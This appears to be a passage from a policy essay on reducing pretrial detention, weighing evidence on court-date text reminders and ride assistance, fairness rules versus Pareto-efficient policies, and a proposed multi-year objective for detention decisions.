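Car rides might work better than transit cards, but they are hard to organise. Brown (2023), in *Could technology help reduce pretrial incarceration?*, reports that the Santa Clara researchers texted clients offers of free Lyft rides, which many mistook for spam. The team switched to a choice of petrol cards, transit tokens or parking vouchers. ideas42's *National Guide to Improving Court Appearance* cites a forthcoming Massachusetts study in which having court staff arrange rides was not an effective process. The guide also notes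 that many rideshare programmes require a working smartphone, which some of the poorest defendants lack.

The evidence for reminders is much stronger. In Santa Clara they reduced jailing for missed court dates by about a fifth and cost roughly 60 cents per defendant per case. Excluding setup costs, that comes to about $43 for each person kept out of jail, or about $300 if the true effect is at the bottom of the confidence interval. The effects were similar for people facing felony and misdemeanour charges.

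Most of the evidence favours text message reminders, although results in earlier trials ranged from a 39% fall in missed arraignments to a small, statistically insignificant rise in warrants. *Court date reminders reduce court nonappearance* (Zottola, Crozier and colleagues, 2023) combined 12 studies of texts, calls and postcards, covering 79,255 people, and found a significant reduction in missed court dates. *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports relative reductions of 11% to 61% in such studies. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that text reminders and a clearer summons form reduced missed dates in New York City by 13% to 21%.

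Reminders are cheap enough to send to everybody, so a court has little reason to use risk scores or estimates of individual effects to decide who should get them. How people enrol matters far more. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Investments in Text Reminders Bring State Courts Big Gains* (2026), 90% of people with eligible cases get reminders in Arizona, which enrols them automatically. In Pennsylvania, where people have to sign up, only 2% had done so.

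### Efficient policies and fairness rules

A policy is Pareto efficient if no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. In the example with 100 rides, the splits of 60–40, 55–45 and 50–50 are all efficient as long as the office chooses the most responsive clients in each group. Dividing the rides equally but choosing recipients at random is inefficient, because the office could increase attendance while keeping the division equal.

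Fairness rules can force a decision-maker into inefficient policies. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues studied two families of these rules in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). One requires treating people equally if they would respond to a decision in the same way, and includes the definition of racial fairness that Imai and colleagues used in Dane County. The other limits the effect of race on decisions, including indirect effects, such as when race affects schooling and schooling affects test scores.

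They proved that both families almost always lead to policies that everyone in a large class of stakeholders would reject in favour of the same alternative. In their main example, a college that follows such a rule admits fewer students who will graduate, and a less diverse class, than it could by pursuing both aims directly. One prominent rule requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

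This is a strong argument against using these rules to produce good outcomes. It is weaker against someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself, because the proof assumes that stakeholders judge policies by their results. A person who objects to letting race influence a decision, even indirectly, might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to prevent it.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider every possible rule for a yes-or-no decision and a wide range of measures of fairness between groups. The efficient rules always apply thresholds to each person's probability of success, and the thresholds can differ between groups. This holds however the designer builds the system, so a county that knows how the probabilities are distributed in each group can compare its own policy with the best available trade-offs.

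Some of these rules select people with lower chances of success ahead of people with higher ones. This can happen when fairness depends on how much each group benefits and the people least likely to succeed gain the most from being chosen. A lender, for instance, might have to pass over its safest applicants in one group. Members of that group could reasonably object that the rule treats them unfairly as individuals, even though it is the most efficient rule under the chosen measure of fairness between groups.

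### An objective for several years of detention

*Learning to Be Fair* focuses on the immediate effects of a decision, though its authors write that the approach could in theory include later effects on society. For detention, the objective might look like this:

U(π) = Σ v(j, t) E[Y(j, t)] − Σ κ(g) B(g) − Σ λ(g) |B(g) − B|

Here Y(j, t) is outcome j in year t, such as a violent crime or a month of work, and v(j, t) is its value, which is negative for harms. B(g) is the average burden of detention on group g, and B is the average for everyone. The weight κ(g) penalizes the total burden on a group, while λ(g) penalizes the gap between groups. Without κ, a court could score better on the objective by jailing more people from the group it detains least.

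A designer would have to specify four things:

- **The decisions available.** They might include reminders, supervised release and jail stays of different lengths. The method can choose only among the options it is given. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that judges could reduce jailing more simply by issuing fewer bench warrants, an option that no ranking of clients for rides would reveal.
- **The outcomes and their values.** The designer needs to say how a violent crime compares with a lost job or a month in jail, and whether harm in five years counts as much as harm now. The list must cover harm to victims as well as to defendants.
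- **The equity terms.** These require a choice of groups and weights. The burden could be an average over defendants or over all residents, and only the second would register a rise in arrests.
- **The limits.** Jail places and money are limited, and because US law restricts the use of race, the groups may have to be neighbourhoods or income bands.

The designer would also have to measure four things:

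- **The effect of each decision on each outcome, for different kinds of people.** Comparisons between lenient and strict judges provide this only for marginal defendants, and even the large study of Philadelphia and Miami-Dade left the effect on work uncertain. Separate estimates for each group would be less certain still.
- **Early signs of later outcomes.** A county that handles 10,000 defendants a year would make 30,000 decisions before it saw the first three-year results. It could use an early measure instead, such as whether a person still has a job after three months, but that measure might mislead. In Santa Clara, 2.9% of clients who confirmed by text that they would attend got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who did not confirm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could not tell whether confirming made people more likely to attend or whether reliable people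 were more likely to confirm.
- **Effects on other people.** If each additional detention in a neighbourhood does at least as much shared harm as the one before, a designer can approximate the harm with straight lines and still use a linear program. If the first few detentions do most of the harm, the best policy may be much harder to find.
- **What judges do with the advice.** The calculation assumes that someone carries out the policy, but judges in Kentucky often ignored a much simpler recommendation.

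The first measurement is the hardest, because few people would accept a trial that jailed defendants at random. Randomly assigning reminders, rides or voluntary services is much easier to defend, since the worst result is usually a missed chance to help. A county could therefore apply the method to those decisions first, and follow participants for several years to learn which early measures predict how they fare later.
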